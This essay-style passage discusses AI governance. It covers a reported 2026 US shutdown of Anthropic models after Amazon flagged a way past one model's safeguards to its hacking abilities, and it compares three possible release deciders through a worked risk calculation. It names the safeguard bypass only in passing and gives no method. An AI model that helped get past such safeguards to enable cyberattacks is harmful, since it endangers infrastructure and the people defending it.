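In June 2026, the American government showed how quickly a state can stop a model. Amazon had told officials about a way to get past the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 and reach its hacking abilities. According to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), Anthropic had 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos. The government imposed strict export controls, and the company took both models offline.

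That is far faster than any trust or citizens' panel could act, and speed could save lives if a model were helping someone attack a power grid. But the public could not judge whether the danger justified the decision. Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of the security company Veracode, told Fortune (2026) that there was "nothing open and public" about how officials were deciding. The shutdown also hurt people defending against hackers, because companies used the same models to find flaws in their own software.

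Amazon's role is troubling too, because it competed with Anthropic as well as investing in it and supplying it. Its warning may have been entirely justified, but secrecy makes it hard to tell whether Amazon was acting in the public interest or trying to harm a rival. Investors had little protection either. Semafor reported that the controls complicated Anthropic's planned listing, because one of its main products was no longer on sale.

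A government that controlled AI could also use that control for its own ends. McDonnell and Rozenshtein think that governments may become the most dangerous actors if they enter a military AI race. The Pentagon had already punished Anthropic for refusing to allow some military uses. If the state had controlled Anthropic's board, the company might not have refused. A government that chose a chatbot's values could also make it favour the ruling party in millions of conversations a day.

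Letting a state stop a release is safer than letting it direct what a company builds. Even that power needs limits, because an official can threaten to block a harmless model unless the company changes its politics. For each block, the law could require written reasons, quick court review and a new decision every few weeks. It could also keep the power away from agencies that buy AI for military use.

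Just Security argues that a government that refuses to regulate the most powerful developers still needs their products, which gives those developers power over it. B Cavello of the Aspen Institute, interviewed in Mother Jones' *What AI regulation and ownership could be* (2026), would rather build open, publicly accountable models so that a few companies are no longer "the only players in town". This would spread power more widely than any change to a board, but nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it, so the approach suits models that are useful and fairly safe.

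### One release, three deciders

Suppose a company is ready to sell a model that would earn its investors $1 billion a month and give users $500 million a month in value beyond what they pay. The company's staff think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone will use it for a cyberattack that does $1 trillion of damage. Outside testers put the chance at 1 in 50. Three more months of work would remove the danger.

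The delay would cost investors $3 billion and users $1.5 billion, a total of $4.5 billion. The expected damage from releasing now is $1 billion if the staff are right and $20 billion if the testers are. If *w* is the probability that the testers are right, the expected damage in billions of dollars is 1 + 19*w*. This exceeds the cost of delay when *w* is above about 18%, so the company should wait if *w* is above that level, even if the testers are probably wrong.

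| Decider | Who is heard | Who can stop the release | Who compensates investors for delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust-elected board | Executives and staff; outside testers if the directors invite them | A majority of directors | Nobody, though buyers may have paid less for their shares |
| Citizen panel with a veto | Both sides, in front of the panel | A majority of the panel | Nobody, unless the charter or a law creates a fund |
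| European Commission | The company, independent experts and the Commission's own evaluators | The Commission, in the EU only | Normally nobody, if the restriction is lawful |

A trust-elected board might release the model even if every director cared only about the public. If the directors heard only the staff's estimate, they would compare $1 billion of expected damage with a $4.5 billion cost and see no reason to wait.

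The citizen panel would hear both estimates but could not check either itself. Taking a month to meet and decide would cost investors $1 billion, even if the panel approved the release. It would therefore make sense to call a panel only when qualified testers seriously disagreed. The panel's veto would also need protection in law or in a charter that the founders could not amend alone.

The Commission could test the model instead of relying on the company's estimate. If a quarter of the sales were in the EU, a three-month restriction there would cost investors about $750 million. But the model would stay on sale in other countries, and an attacker there could still use it against a European hospital. An American regulator could do more to reduce the danger because it could act directly against an American developer.

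A public fund could repay the investors' $3 billion. If the testers were right, the public would still avoid $20 billion of expected damage, far more than it spent. But taxpayers would be paying a company not to endanger them, and the company would have a reason to exaggerate its lost profits. American courts rarely require such payments. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that landowners near Lake Tahoe were not automatically entitled to compensation for a 32-month ban on all building on their land. Courts would probably treat investors in an AI company similarly.

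In this example, the decision depends more on which estimates the decision-makers hear than on who appointed them. Requiring them to hear from testers the company did not choose would improve all three arrangements without taking away anyone's votes.
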